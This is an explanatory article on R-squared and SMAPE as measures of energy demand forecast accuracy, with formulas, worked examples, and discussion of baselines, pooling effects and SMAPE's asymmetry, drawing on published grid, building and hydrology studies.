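# R-squared and SMAPE as measures of energy demand forecast accuracy

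## What do R-squared and SMAPE measure?

R-squared and the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) measure the accuracy of a forecast. Energy forecasters predict demand, also called load, which is the energy that a country, a building or a household uses per unit of time. Its units are typically gigawatts (GW) for a country and kilowatt-hours (kWh) per half-hour for a home. R-squared compares a forecast's errors with how much demand varied, and equals 1 for a perfect forecast. SMAPE is an average percentage error, and equals 0 for a perfect forecast. The formulas are the same for electricity, gas and heat.

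People use scores like these to choose between forecasting methods. A grid operator has to keep generation equal to demand at every moment and pays for reserve power to cover its forecast errors. The Texas operator, ERCOT, publishes hourly forecasts from all its load models side by side and flags the one it was using at the time. It also charts its average percentage error each month for forecasts made 3 hours, 6 hours and a day ahead. Electricity suppliers need forecasts to plan how much power to buy. Building managers can schedule heating and ventilation around forecasts, and have to weigh accuracy against the data and computing time that each method needs, as *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Short-Term Electricity-Load Forecasting by Deep Learning* (Dong, Huang and colleagues,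 2024) cites 1984 figures from a British electricity company, for which a 1% cut in forecast error was worth £10 million a year.

### Demand from a whole region down to one home

The difficulty of forecasting demand depends heavily on how many users the meter adds together. Demand across a country or large region never comes near zero, and millions of separate decisions average out, leaving variation that follows the weather and the calendar. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (Ghanavati and Mosallaei, 2026) reports that daily demand in New England, a grid of six US states, ranged from about 225,000 to over 500,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) between February 2020 and March 2023, with a mean near 325,000.

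A feeder, further down the grid, is the low-voltage line that supplies one street or a few. Haben, Arora and colleagues (2021) note in *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* that a feeder serves about 50 households on average. They plotted a week of Irish smart-meter data for household groups of different sizes. The curves look fairly smooth above roughly 100 households and grow steadily more jagged below that.

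A single household's demand is harder still to forecast, because every trip away and every heater left on overnight affects the meter reading. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) studied five years of daily readings from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. Median daily use ranged from about 7 kWh in the lowest-using home to about 36 kWh in the highest, and one home used 178 kWh in a single day. Of the 70,718 daily readings, 424 were below 1 kWh and 90 were exactly zero.

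Many homes and feeders now also have local generation. Net load is demand minus that generation, and it can fall to zero or below. A house that uses 1 kWh in a sunny half-hour while its roof panels produce 2 kWh has a net load of −1 kWh. Percentage errors are unreliable for such values.

### From errors to scores

All the scores in this section apply to point forecasts, which predict a single value, f, for each time step. The actual, y, is the value the meter later records. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches, and "short-term" usually means a few hours to several days. Researchers score forecasters on a test set, a period they did not use to build the model, because a flexible model can fit the past closely and still predict badly. For example, Vasulkar and colleagues tested eleven forecasters on one university building in Delft over 57 days in early 2024. Each forecaster predicted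 the next 24 hours once a day, giving 1,368 pairs of y and f.

The error at each step is y − f. A plain average of the errors is of little use as a measure of accuracy, because forecasts that are too high cancel forecasts that are too low. The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the sign, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors first and takes the root at the end:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |y − f|

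RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (y − f)² ]

Here n is the number of time steps and Σ means the sum over all of them. Both scores range from 0 upwards and are in units of demand, such as megawatts. RMSE squares the errors, which gives large ones more weight. Four hourly forecasts that each miss by 2 GW have an MAE and an RMSE of 2 GW. Three perfect hours and one miss of 8 GW also have an MAE of 2 GW, but an RMSE of 4 GW. An operator who can absorb small misses easily but large ones only with great difficulty has reason to prefer RMSE.

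An error in megawatts (MW) is hard to compare across systems of different sizes. NESO (2026), the British operator, gave its demand forecasting error for July 2026 as 813 MW, but a reader needs to know the size of British demand to judge whether that is good. Kazmi and Tao, in *How good are TSO load and renewable generation forecasts*, examined the day-ahead forecasts published by national grid operators in 16 European countries. Hourly error grew roughly in line with demand, by about 25 MWh for each additional GWh of load, so MAE alone makes operators of large grids look worse. Spain had a higher MAE than Belgium (307 MW against 250 MW) but a smaller error as a share of average demand (1.09% against 2.56%).

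The most common relative score is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the actual at the same step:

MAPE = (100%/n) Σ |y − f| / |y|

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which SMAPE modifies, has no units, starts at 0 and has no upper limit. A manager with no statistical training can understand it, which probably explains much of its popularity. It is undefined whenever actual demand is zero, which happens in households but never on a regional grid.

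Dividing by demand does not make every comparison fair, though. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, took hourly data from a Californian utility and forecast the demand of random groups of homes one hour ahead, from a single home to 100,000. For each group they divided RMSE by mean demand. The results followed a curve:

relative error = √( α₀ / Wᵖ + α₁ )

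W is the group's mean hourly demand in kWh, and α₀, α₁ and p are constants fitted to the data. With the constants for a simple time-series model, the curve gives errors of about 54% for one home using 1 kWh an hour, 10% for a group using 50 kWh, and 2% for a group using 100,000 kWh. The first term shrinks as customers join but the second does not, so adding homes beyond roughly 2,000 helps little. Forecasting methods have improved since 2014, but the curve's shape comes from averaging, so a better method does not remove it. A relative error of 5% would therefore be remarkably low for a house, though it is mediocre for a country.

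R-squared takes a different yardstick, the spread of demand:

R-squared = 1 − Σ (y − f)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

The symbol ȳ is the mean of the actuals in the test set. The numerator is the forecast's total squared error, and the denominator is the total squared error of a baseline that predicts ȳ at every step. Nobody could use this baseline in practice, because ȳ is unknown until the test period is over. A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit. Many authors, including Ghanavati and Mosallaei, describe R-squared as the share of the variance in demand that the model explains. This interpretation comes from linear regression, where R-squared cannot be negative on the data used for fitting. It can be negative on a test set, where a "share" of −0.2 is meaningless, so it is safer to interpret R-squared as a comparison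 with the mean. Some authors, including Kazmi and Tao, instead use "R2" for the squared correlation between forecasts and actuals, which ignores bias and scale.

SMAPE goes back to percentages and changes what the error is a percentage of. Where MAPE divides by the actual, SMAPE divides by the average of the actual and the forecast:

SMAPE = (100%/n) Σ 2|y − f| / (|y| + |f|)

SMAPE addresses two problems with MAPE. It is still defined when the actual value is zero, unless the forecast is also zero. It also limits how much a single time step can affect the average, because |y − f| never exceeds |y| + |f| and each term therefore stays between 0 and 200%. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Recurrent Network for Short Term Load Forecasting Across Diverse Consumers* (2025) gives the problem with zeros as one reason for preferring SMAPE to MAPE.

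Readers should check a paper's SMAPE formula before interpreting the score. Some papers leave out the factor 2, which halves the score and makes it run from 0 to 100%. *From Dense to Sparse* (2025), a study of residential load, omits the 2 and also divides total error by total demand plus total forecast instead of averaging step by step. The choice of formula can change how a forecast is rated. *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* (2026), which covers voltage and similar grid measurements rather than demand, counts a SMAPE below 10% as good and one up to 25% as acceptable. A score of 16% is acceptable on that scale, but the halved formula would give the same forecasts 8%, which is good. Units also vary. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) lists a SMAPE of 0.059 for its baseline, which is 5.9%.

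### A worked example

Suppose a country's electricity demand was 20, 25, 40 and 60 GW at four points in a day, and forecaster B predicted 23, 28, 43 and 60 GW. Mean actual demand was 36.25 GW.

| Actual (GW) | Forecast (GW) | Absolute error | Squared error | Squared distance of actual from mean | SMAPE term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23 | 3 | 9 | 264.06 | 6/43 = 14.0% |
| 25 | 28 | 3 | 9 | 126.56 | 6/53 = 11.3% |
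| 40 | 43 | 3 | 9 | 14.06 | 6/83 = 7.2% |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 564.06 | 0/120 = 0% |
| **Sum** | | 9 | 27 | 968.75 | 32.5% |

The MAE is 9/4 = 2.25 GW and the RMSE is √(27/4) = 2.60 GW. R-squared is 1 − 27/968.75 = 0.972. SMAPE is 32.5%/4 = 8.1%, or 4.1% in the halved version. MAPE, which divides the three misses by the actual demand of 20, 25 and 40 GW, is 8.6%.

Forecaster B made the same 3 GW error three times. Each error adds 9 to the squared-error column, whatever the level of demand. In the SMAPE column, the error at 20 GW counts for almost twice as much as the one at 40 GW, which is why the two scores can rank forecasters differently.

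### On one test set, R-squared ranks as RMSE does

R-squared looks like a separate piece of evidence from RMSE, and on a single test set it is not. The sum of squared errors is n times the square of RMSE. The sum on the bottom of the fraction is n times the square of s, the standard deviation of the actuals. The n cancels, which leaves

R-squared = 1 − (RMSE / s)²

The value of s depends only on the actuals, so it is the same for every forecaster who predicts the same hours, and R-squared and RMSE rank those forecasters in the same order from best to worst. In the example, s is 15.56 GW, so B's RMSE of 2.60 GW gives an R-squared of 1 − (2.60/15.56)² = 0.972, as before. An RMSE of 4 GW on those hours would give 0.934.

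In two published comparisons, models come in the same order by RMSE and by R-squared, apart from one tie caused by rounding. Vasulkar and colleagues' eleven forecasters range from a pretrained network called TimesFM 3.0 (RMSE of 30.26 kWh, R-squared of 0.798) to a rule that copies the previous day (60.45 kWh, 0.196). Solving the formula for s gives about 67 kWh for both of these forecasters. The tie is among Ghanavati and Mosallaei's ten models for New England, where two models with RMSEs of 9,066 and 9,068 MWh both have an R-squared of 0.901.

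The identity holds only if both scores come from the same pooled set of hours. Vasulkar and colleagues compute R-squared over all test hours together, not as an average of daily values. Li and Wang (2026), in *Interpretable Kolmogorov-Arnold Network with Feature-Isolated Temporal Attention Mechanism for Electricity Load Forecasting*, compared nine models on the grids of New York, California and Texas, and the two scores ranked the models in the same order on each grid. But their New York figures do not quite fit the identity. Solving it for s gives values from about 2,400 to 2,950 MW, where a pooled calculation would give one value. Perhaps they scored each of the three forecast days separately and then averaged. Such averaging often preserves the order, but is not guaranteed to.

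A paper that ranks its models by both RMSE and R-squared on the same hours will get the same order both times. Unlike RMSE, R-squared shows how large the errors are relative to the variation in demand.

### Which scores forecasters report

R-squared is better established in this field than SMAPE. Dong and colleagues surveyed 650 papers from 2014 to 2023 that applied deep learning to short-term electricity load. Their table of common scores for point forecasts lists mean squared error (the square of RMSE), RMSE, MAE, MAPE and R-squared, but not SMAPE.

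Recent papers also mostly report R-squared alongside error measures. Ghanavati and Mosallaei report RMSE, MAPE and R-squared, and so do Li and Wang. *Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids* (2025) adds MAE to those three, as does *Short-term electricity load forecasting with multi-frequency reconstruction diffusion* (2026), which reports an R-squared of 0.991 or 0.992 and a MAPE of about 1.3% for three Australian states. Others omit R-squared. *Delta-Based Target Reformulation for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026), on demand in the Indian city of Chandigarh, reports only MAE and MAPE, citing operators' wide use of MAPE for benchmarking. *Extreme Low-State Quantized Transformer for Electricity-Load Forecasting* (2026) uses RMSE divided by mean load as its main score because it allows comparison between series of different sizes.

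SMAPE is used more often where the series differ widely in scale or come close to zero, as in the 2025 study of diverse consumers, which also uses MAE and RMSE. It owes some of its standing in forecasting generally to the M4 competition, a benchmark contest in which it was one of two official measures (Cerqueira et al., 2025, *ModelRadar*). The other was a scaled error, which is the forecast's error divided by that of a simple baseline.

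Cerqueira et al. also note that there is no consensus on the best score, and that with a large enough sample most scores rank the same forecaster best. The scores nearly agreed over 1,368 hours at the Delft building. The version of TimesFM 3.0 that received weather and calendar data was best by MAE, RMSE, R-squared and MAPE. The version that received only past consumption was best only by SMAPE, at 14.94% against 15.27%.

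## When does a high R-squared say little about a demand forecast?

R-squared measures a forecast against the mean of the test period, which is a very weak baseline for energy demand. Grid operators already know that load differs between 4 a.m. on a Sunday and 6 p.m. on a Tuesday, so part of any demand forecaster's R-squared comes from reproducing familiar daily and weekly patterns.

Suppose a country's hourly demand has a standard deviation of 6 GW over the test year. A seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same hour a day or a week earlier, has an RMSE of 2 GW, so its R-squared is 1 − (2/6)² = 0.89. A carefully built model with an RMSE of 1.8 GW has an R-squared of 1 − (1.8/6)² = 0.91. Both scores look excellent, but the naive forecast needs only past meter readings, and the model removes only 1 − (1.8/2)² = 19% of the naive forecast's squared error.

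How well the seasonal naive forecast scores depends on how closely demand repeats itself. Let ρ be the correlation between demand and its value one day or one week earlier. If the mean and spread of demand are stable over that interval, the mean squared error of copying is 2s²(1 − ρ), where s is the standard deviation, and therefore

R-squared of the copy = 1 − 2(1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1

A correlation of 0.944 gives the R-squared of 0.89 in the example. Below a correlation of 0.5, copying does worse than predicting the mean. At the Delft university building that Vasulkar and colleagues studied, copying the previous day gave an R-squared of only 0.196, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. This is probably partly because the building empties at weekends, which makes the copy wrong every Saturday and Monday. The best model's 0.798 was a real improvement over copying there, but on a large,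 regular grid the same R-squared could be worse than copying.

A reader can tell these cases apart only if the study reports a simple baseline. Ghanavati and Mosallaei did not compare their ten New England models with a seasonal naive forecast. Their best model, CatBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, had an R-squared of 0.917. In their analysis of its inputs, the previous day's demand had the most influence. A forecast that copied that demand might also have scored fairly well, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

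### Seasonal benchmarks in hydrology

Hydrologists have argued for decades about the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which dates from 1970 and is the R-squared formula applied to river flow. Melsen, Puy and colleagues (2025), in *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology*, attribute its dominance partly to social factors within the field.

Rivers in snowy mountains swell every spring and shrink every autumn, much as demand rises every morning and falls every night. In 1978 Garrick and colleagues proposed that a river model should have to beat the average flow for each calendar day. Later authors found that this calendar average can score above 0.8 by itself in high-mountain rivers. Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*, recount this history and show where the high scores come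 from. They split the variance of flow into a seasonal part, a part that varies from year to year and an irregular part, in such a way that the three add up to the total. The calendar average reproduces the seasonal part exactly and misses everything else, so

score of the calendar average = 1 − (total variance − seasonal variance) / total variance = seasonal variance / total variance

Any other model's score is the average of its scores on the three parts, weighted by each part's share of the variance.

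The same arithmetic works for demand, with an average weekly profile in place of the calendar average. Suppose the profile accounts for 85% of the variance. A forecast that reproduces the profile and has an R-squared of 0.2 on the remainder gets 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.88 overall. With an R-squared of 0.5 on the remainder, it gets 0.925. The remainder contains the cold snaps, heatwaves and unusual holidays that operators most need help with, but this large difference in skill changes the overall R-squared by less than 0.05.

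To check whether this matters in practice, Ruzzante and colleagues reanalysed published simulations from 18 river models. The models consistently scored highest in strongly seasonal catchments, but they were worse at reproducing year-to-year changes there. The evidence is about rivers, but the mechanism is purely arithmetical and needs only a strong cycle, which energy demand also has.

### The score depends on how much demand varied

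Forecast errors of the same size can give very different R-squared values, depending on how much demand varies in the test set. An RMSE of 1 GW gives an R-squared of 1 − (1/6)² = 0.97 if the standard deviation of demand is 6 GW, but 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75 if it is 2 GW. In a country with cold winters, demand varies much more over a full year than over a mild spring month, so the choice of test period alone can make a model look better or worse.

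In the New England benchmark, daily demand had a standard deviation of about 60,000 MWh over the three years of data. The test set covered only 165 days, from late August 2022 to early February 2023, so it included no spring and no June or July. CatBoost's RMSE of 8,316 MWh and R-squared of 0.917 imply a standard deviation of about 29,000 MWh in that period. With the three-year standard deviation, the same RMSE would have given an R-squared of 0.98. The R-squared of the weakest of the ten models, a recurrent neural network with an RMSE of 22,808 MWh, would have risen from 0.376 to 0.86.

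This calculation is only illustrative, because the errors would not have stayed the same size through a hot July. In *Factors Affecting Load Forecast Accuracy*, Hong (2017) lists sixteen factors that affect forecast errors, including season, time of day, load size and weather stability. Errors are typically larger in summer and winter than in spring and autumn. When he applied one method to many areas, the percentage errors differed widely, reaching double or triple digits in some industrial areas.

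Ghanavati and Mosallaei write that R-squared "facilitates comparison across datasets of different magnitudes". This is true in the narrow sense that multiplying every actual and forecast value by ten leaves R-squared unchanged. But when two grids have the same average demand and the same forecast errors, R-squared is higher for the grid whose demand varies more.

### Pooling regions pushes the score towards 1

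A single R-squared computed over several regions of different sizes can be close to 1 even when the forecasts are useless. In the following example, a forecaster predicts demand in a small and a large region for two hours, giving each region's average both times.

| Region | Actual (GW) | Forecast (GW) | Squared error | Squared distance from own region's mean | Squared distance from pooled mean (21 GW) |
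|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 400 |
| Small | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 324 |
| Large | 38 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 289 |
| Large | 42 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 441 |
| **Sum** | | | 10 | 10 | 1,454 |

Within each region, the forecast is only as accurate as always predicting that region's mean, so R-squared is exactly 0 in both. When the regions are pooled, R-squared is 1 − 10/1,454 = 0.993, because almost all of the variation in the pooled data is the difference in size between the regions, which every forecaster knows beforehand. The same would happen with a pooled score for a set of homes, such as the 38 in Erbil, whose typical use differed about fivefold.

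In general, let E be the total squared error, W the squared variation of the actuals around their own group means, and B the variation that comes from differences between the group means. Then

pooled R-squared = 1 − E / (W + B)

If B were zero, the pooled score would be a weighted average of the groups' scores. Since B can only add to the denominator, the pooled score is never below the lowest group score and can be above the highest.

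The groups can also be periods of time. In *The divide and measure nonconformity*, Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024) describe a river model that scores 0.77 on an ordinary stretch of time, 0.75 on a flood and 0.80 on the two together. They link the effect to Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups changes or reverses a pattern found within each one. They split one gauging station's record into low and high flows and constructed simulations with chosen scores on each part. The overall score was never below the lower of the two part scores, and it often exceeded the higher. They also scored a neural network year by year on a river in a dry area. It scored below zero in four of the years, but its score for the whole period was higher than in any single year.

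Their remedy is to calculate the variance in the denominator from one fixed reference period, such as the data used to build the model, and use it for every part of the test. The score is then a rescaled mean squared error, so the score for the whole test always lies between the lowest and highest scores for its parts. Demand forecast scores for January and May become comparable, in that a higher score always means a smaller mean squared error, but the baseline is no harder to beat.

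Computing R-squared separately for each region and averaging the results avoids the effect of B, but it divides each region's squared error by that region's own variance, so a region where demand hardly moves can dominate the average. Suppose demand has a standard deviation of 6 GW in region 1 and 0.5 GW in region 2. Forecaster P has RMSEs of 2 GW and 0.4 GW in the two regions, and forecaster Q has 1 GW and 0.6 GW. P's R-squared values are 0.89 and 0.36, which average 0.62. Q's are 0.97 and −0.44, which average 0.27. P has the higher average even though Q's RMSE is half of P's in region 1 and only 0.2 GW higher in region 2. Q's average squared error is lower, at 0.68 GW² against 2.08 GW² for P.

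Across several test sets, R-squared and RMSE can rank forecasters differently. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) analyses such reversals for the river-flow version of R-squared and warns that the average score becomes unstable when a series varies little. It suggests adding a constant to the denominator, though this generally also changes which forecast is best.

### R-squared is not the squared correlation

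The squared correlation, which some papers also call R-squared, can be 1 even when the forecast is badly wrong. Suppose demand is 20, 25, 40 and 60 GW, as in the worked example above, and a forecaster predicts exactly half of each value: 10, 12.5, 20 and 30 GW. An operator who relied on these forecasts would schedule only half the generation the country needed. The squared correlation is still 1, because the forecasts are exactly proportional to demand. But the squared errors sum to 1,556.25, compared with 968.75 for always predicting the mean, so R-squared is 1 − 1,556.25/968.75 = −0.61.

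The link between the two statistics is an exact formula:

R-squared = 2αr − α² − β²

Here r is the correlation, α is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the actuals, and β is the average error divided by the standard deviation of the actuals. The forecaster above has r = 1, α = 0.5 and β = −1.165, which gives 1 − 0.25 − 1.357 = −0.61. The squared correlation depends only on r.

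The formula also shows how little a single R-squared reveals about what is wrong with a forecast. With a standard deviation of 6 GW, each of the following forecasters scores exactly 0.96 and has an RMSE of 1.2 GW:

- one who is 1.2 GW too high in every hour (β = 0.2)
- one who gets the timing and the average right but exaggerates every swing by 20% (α = 1.2)
- one with no bias and the right amount of variation, whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.98 with demand

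An operator could correct a constant 1.2 GW error by subtracting it, but could not correct the scattered errors of the forecaster with the imperfect correlation this way. *Evaluating Catchment Models as Multiple Working Hypotheses* (2020) made the same comparison for river flow by corrupting a series in 20 steps with bias, wrong variability or weaker correlation. The Nash–Sutcliffe score fell at very different rates for the three kinds of error, and the study concludes that the score is an unreliable way to interpret errors.

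The two statistics share a name because R-squared equals the squared correlation when a linear regression with a constant term is scored on the same data used to fit it. In that case, the average error is zero. On new data, the two generally differ.

### A good fit to the past

An R-squared computed on the data used to fit a model is an in-sample score, so it measures how closely the model follows demand already seen rather than how accurately it predicts new demand. *Regression for M&V*, a guide from the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a US federal power agency, points out that adding any variable to a regression raises its in-sample R-squared, whether or not the variable helps to predict. The guide recommends an adjusted R-squared, which penalizes each extra variable. It also describes a more direct check, which is to fit the model without some of the data and then look at its errors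 on those data.

In the New England study, adding counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths improved the fit of one model, XGBoost, but not its forecasts. The variables reduced its error on the training data from 3,670 to 2,121 MWh, but its error on the later test data rose slightly, from 9,435 to 9,507 MWh. The model had learned patterns from the pandemic years that no longer held by autumn 2022. Even without the COVID-19 variables, the test error was more than twice the training error, which shows how much an in-sample score can overstate forecast accuracy.

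Over longer horizons, even a simple model that fits past demand without overfitting can forecast poorly. For example, if a utility's annual sales rise by 2 units a year, from 100 in the first year to 118 in the tenth, a straight line fits them with an R-squared of 1. If sales then stay at 118 for the next ten years, the line predicts 138 for the final year, which is 17% too high.

Something like this happened to utilities in the western United States. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, compared the long-term plans of 12 of them with their customers' later electricity use. Over planning periods that began in the mid-2000s and ended in 2014, all but one utility overestimated the growth of energy use. Eight of the eleven that reported peak forecasts also overestimated the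 growth of peak demand. The utilities that projected the fastest growth had the slowest actual growth. Most of the utilities had expected a quick recovery from the 2008–2009 recession, as after earlier recessions, and they kept overestimating even after revising their forecasts downwards.

Carvallo and colleagues found that utilities with more complex models had somewhat smaller errors, but concluded that the extra complexity may benefit planning only slightly. The main error was in the assumptions about future economic conditions. An in-sample R-squared cannot test those assumptions, because the model is fitted using actual economic growth, while the forecast has to use a guess.

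### What building-energy guidance requires

Engineers who verify energy savings routinely use R-squared, despite scepticism about it in their guidance. After a building gets new lighting or air conditioning, nobody can measure how much energy it would have used without them, so engineers fit a baseline model to the old bills, usually using weather data. They count the difference between the model's predictions and the new bills as the saving. The standard reference is Guideline 14 from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers.

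*Leveraging ASHRAE 14 Guidelines for Robust Building Energy Modeling/Computer Simulation* (Casimirri, 2025) summarises the guideline's criteria for calibrating a computer simulation of a building. Average bias must be within ±5% for monthly data and ±10% for hourly data. The limits for CV(RMSE), which is RMSE divided by mean energy use, are 15% for monthly data and 30% for hourly data. These criteria do not include R-squared.

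Nor does it appear in the guideline's formula for the uncertainty of a claimed saving. For monthly bills and a confidence level of 68%, the formula is approximately

relative uncertainty = 1.26 × (CV(RMSE) / F) × √[ (n + 2) / (n × m) ]

F is the saving as a share of baseline energy use, n is the number of months before the upgrade, and m is the number after it. The guideline requires a result below 50%. Stetz (2019), in *M&V Focus Issue # 5*, uses the formula to argue that engineers pay too much attention to R-squared, and gives two projects in Riyadh as evidence.

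One project covered 19 mosques, whose energy use followed the weather closely because air conditioning accounted for most of it. The average R-squared was above 0.9, yet the average uncertainty of the savings was almost 30%. One mosque exceeded the guideline's limit with an uncertainty of 81%, mainly because its expected saving was only 9%. The other project was an office complex with a large data centre that ran day and night. Its weather model had an R-squared of just 0.38, but energy use was so steady that CV(RMSE) was 0.16. With an expected saving of 30% and 46 months of past bills, the uncertainty was 20%. Choosing by R-squared would therefore have favoured the mosque models, even though their savings were less certain on average.

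BPA gives an R-squared above 0.75 as a rule of thumb for monthly bills, but adds that a high value is not enough and that a low one does not prove a model poor. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL, 2019) suggests an R-squared above 0.7 together with a CV(RMSE) below 25% for savings claims that use detailed meter data. An R-squared above 0.75 means the RMSE is less than half the standard deviation of energy use. A model can therefore fail this test with very small errors if a building's use is steady, or pass it with large errors if use varies widely.

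### What R-squared is good for

Despite these problems, R-squared has advantages. It has no units, so readers can interpret it without knowing the size of the grid. A negative R-squared always means that a constant forecast would have had a smaller total squared error, whereas a MAPE or CV(RMSE) of 5% may be good or terrible depending on how hard the series is to predict.

The weakest New England model had a MAPE of 5.4%, which sounds respectable. Its R-squared of 0.376 gives a more accurate impression, because it means that the network's RMSE was only about 21% below that of predicting the same demand every day. The data centre in Riyadh is similar. Its model's CV(RMSE) of 0.16 met the requirement for estimating savings, but Stetz notes that the plain monthly average would have given 0.19. The low R-squared correctly reflected how little the weather model improved on that average, although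 it was the wrong statistic for the uncertainty of the saving.

Hydrologists are arguing over whether to keep using the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. Williams (2025) wants the field to abandon it for RMSE and MAE because it mixes a model's accuracy with the variability of the river. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, agree that many modellers interpret the score uncritically, but reply that RMSE has the same defect. Errors in megawatts or cubic metres also grow where the quantity varies more, so a low RMSE may only mean that the river is easy to predict. Clark and colleagues add that standard scores allow consistent comparison between models. Their objection to RMSE also holds for demand forecasts, since Hong's list of factors applies to RMSE as much as to R-squared. Neither a raw error nor a comparison with the mean shows whether a model is better than a sensible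 simple method, so the forecaster has to run the simple method too.

### Skill scores against a seasonal baseline

A skill score has the same form as R-squared but replaces the mean with a baseline that the forecaster names:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the model) / (mean squared error of the baseline)

R-squared is a skill score for squared errors whose baseline is the test-set mean. Replacing MSE with MAE for both the forecast and the baseline gives a skill score for absolute errors. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) recommend the seasonal naive forecast as the simplest benchmark for any series with a clear seasonal pattern. They criticize papers at leading machine-learning conferences, including prize winners, for still comparing new methods with unsuitable baselines, such as non-seasonal models on seasonal data.

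When a paper reports R-squared for both the model and the baseline on the same test set, a reader can work out the skill without any other data:

skill = (R-squared of model − R-squared of baseline) / (1 − R-squared of baseline)

For the Delft building, this gives (0.798 − 0.196) / (1 − 0.196) = 0.75 against a forecast that copies the previous day's demand. The best model had a quarter of that forecast's squared error and half its RMSE. The table below gives both scores for the invented grid from the start of the section and for a mild month, when demand varies less and copying the previous day works better.

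| Test set | Forecaster | RMSE (GW) | R-squared | Skill against seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full year, standard deviation 6 GW | Seasonal naive | 2.0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| | Model 1 | 1.8 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| | Model 2 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Mild month, standard deviation 2 GW | Seasonal naive | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0 |
| | Model 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.31 |

Over the full year, the two models differ by 0.06 in R-squared and by 0.56 in skill. Model 2's skill still falls from 0.75 to 0.31 in the mild month, though its RMSE is unchanged. This is because skill, like R-squared, is a ratio, and it depends on how well the baseline forecasts the test period. Skill is better than R-squared for judging whether a model is worth its cost, but skill scores from different grids or seasons are not fully comparable.

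The result also depends on which baseline the author picks. At an office, a copy of last week is usually more accurate than a copy of yesterday, because it matches weekdays with weekdays. An average weekly profile from past data can be more accurate still. If the irregular part of demand is unrelated from one week to the next, the copy of last week has twice the squared error of the profile, because it includes last week's irregularities as well as missing this week's. During a long heatwave, a copy of yesterday does better than the profile, since yesterday's demand already includes the effect of the heat. A careful author reports more than one baseline, or at least the most accurate one.

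A baseline must also use only information that was available when the forecast was due. A utility that submits its forecast at noon for the following day does not yet know this evening's demand, so the baseline for tomorrow evening must use demand from yesterday evening or earlier. A baseline that copied this evening's demand would use data the model didn't have, which would make the model seem less skilful than it is.

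## Does SMAPE treat forecasts that are too high and too low alike?

SMAPE needs no baseline, because it divides each error by the average of the actual and the forecast. It is called "symmetric" because that average is the same whichever of the two numbers was the forecast. SMAPE still penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount, though readers often take "symmetric" to mean that it treats them equally. The difference is negligible for a national grid but large for a single home.

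### Two meanings of symmetry

If demand was 100 GW and the forecast was 150 GW, the SMAPE term is 2 × 50/250 = 40%. If demand was 150 GW and the forecast was 100 GW, the term is again 40%, because swapping the two numbers changes neither the absolute error nor the average. MAPE divides by actual demand alone, so it gives 50% in the first case and 33% in the second.

If demand is held at 100 GW, forecasts of 150 GW and 50 GW both miss by 50 GW, and MAPE is 50% for each. SMAPE is 40% for the high forecast and 2 × 50/150 = 66.7% for the low one, because a low forecast makes the denominator smaller.

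All the forecasters in a test face the same actual values, so their ranking depends on how the score treats different forecasts of one actual value. Swapping the forecast and the actual value doesn't test this. Swapping makes sense when the two numbers have equal standing, like readings from two meters on the same cable, but a forecast is judged against the meter reading. *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, by Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, derives the SMAPE formula from general principles and uses it to explain why some forecasters combine forecasts with a geometric mean.

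In the four-hour example from the first section, demand was 20, 25, 40 and 60 GW, and forecaster B predicted 23, 28, 43 and 60 GW. Forecaster C makes errors of the same size in the other direction, predicting 17, 22, 37 and 60 GW. B and C have the same MAE, RMSE, R-squared and MAPE, but B's SMAPE is 8.1% and C's is 9.2%.

### SMAPE depends on the ratio of forecast to actual

When the actual and the forecast are both positive, a SMAPE term depends only on the ratio f/y. To see this, let x = ln(f/y), the natural logarithm of that ratio, so that f = y·eˣ. Then

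2|y − f| / (y + f) = 2|1 − eˣ| / (1 + eˣ)

because y cancels. Multiplying the top and bottom by e^(−x/2) gives

2|e^(x/2) − e^(−x/2)| / (e^(x/2) + e^(−x/2)) = 2·tanh(|x|/2)

and therefore

SMAPE term = 2·tanh(|ln(f/y)| / 2)

SMAPE treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike when they miss by the same ratio. A forecast of double the actual and a forecast of half the actual both give an error of 66.7%, because SMAPE depends on the size of the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual, and the logarithms of 2 and ½ differ only in sign. This is fair to anyone who considers those two misses equally bad.

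For small errors, the SMAPE term is almost equal to the absolute log ratio, L = |ln(f/y)|, because it is approximately L − L³/12. A forecast 10% too high has a log ratio of 9.531% and a SMAPE term of 9.524%. The difference becomes large for large errors, because the log ratio grows without limit while the SMAPE term approaches 200%.

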